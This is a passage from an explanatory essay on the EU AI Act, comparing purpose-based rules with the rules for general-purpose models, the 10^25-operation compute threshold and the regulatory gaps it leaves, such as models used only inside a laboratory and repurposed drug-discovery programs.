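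But the draft made an assumption similar to the reassurance argument's, that danger comes mainly from systems intended for a dangerous use. GPT-3 was already on the market and had no single purpose. OpenAI never intended GPT-4 to advise on biological weapons, so a rule based on purpose would have missed that ability. Chan and colleagues made a related criticism about agents in 2023. In May of that year, Schuett and colleagues noted that people were still debating how far the Act should cover general-purpose AI.

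The final Act, which became law in 2024, kept the rules about purpose and added rules for general-purpose models. These apply to models that can competently do a wide range of tasks, whatever their developers want them for. Developers have to document such models. If a model poses a "systemic risk", they also have to test it for dangers, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about 500 times the amount at which GPT-3's arithmetic scores jumped.

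Rules of this kind can catch by-products because testers look for what a model can do and don't need to know why it can do it. A company can also estimate the amount of computation before training begins, when nobody yet knows which skills the model will have.

Computation is only a rough measure of capability, though. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given set of skills by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations today would take 10²⁵ next year and about 3 × 10²⁴ the year after, well below the threshold. The Commission can add a smaller model to the list if it judges the model equally capable, but somebody has to notice it first. Testers can also miss dangers they didn't think to look for.

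| System | Rules based on purpose | Rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| A simple program that ranks job applicants | Catch it | Miss it |
| A large chatbot that can advise on biological weapons | Miss it | Catch it, if testers look for the ability |
| A small drug-discovery program that somebody turns to poisons | Miss it | Miss it |
| A powerful model that a laboratory uses only for its own research | Miss it | Largely miss it |

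Most of the duties begin when a company puts a model on the European market, so they don't apply to a model used only inside a laboratory. An automated AI researcher could be very valuable to its developer without being sold. Legislators could close this gap by applying the same duties to internal use.

The drug-discovery program is harder to regulate because its purpose is medicine, it needs little computation, and a law strict enough to cover it would also cover much useful chemistry. Governments may do better to control the ingredients for poisons, because a design can't hurt anyone until somebody makes the poison.
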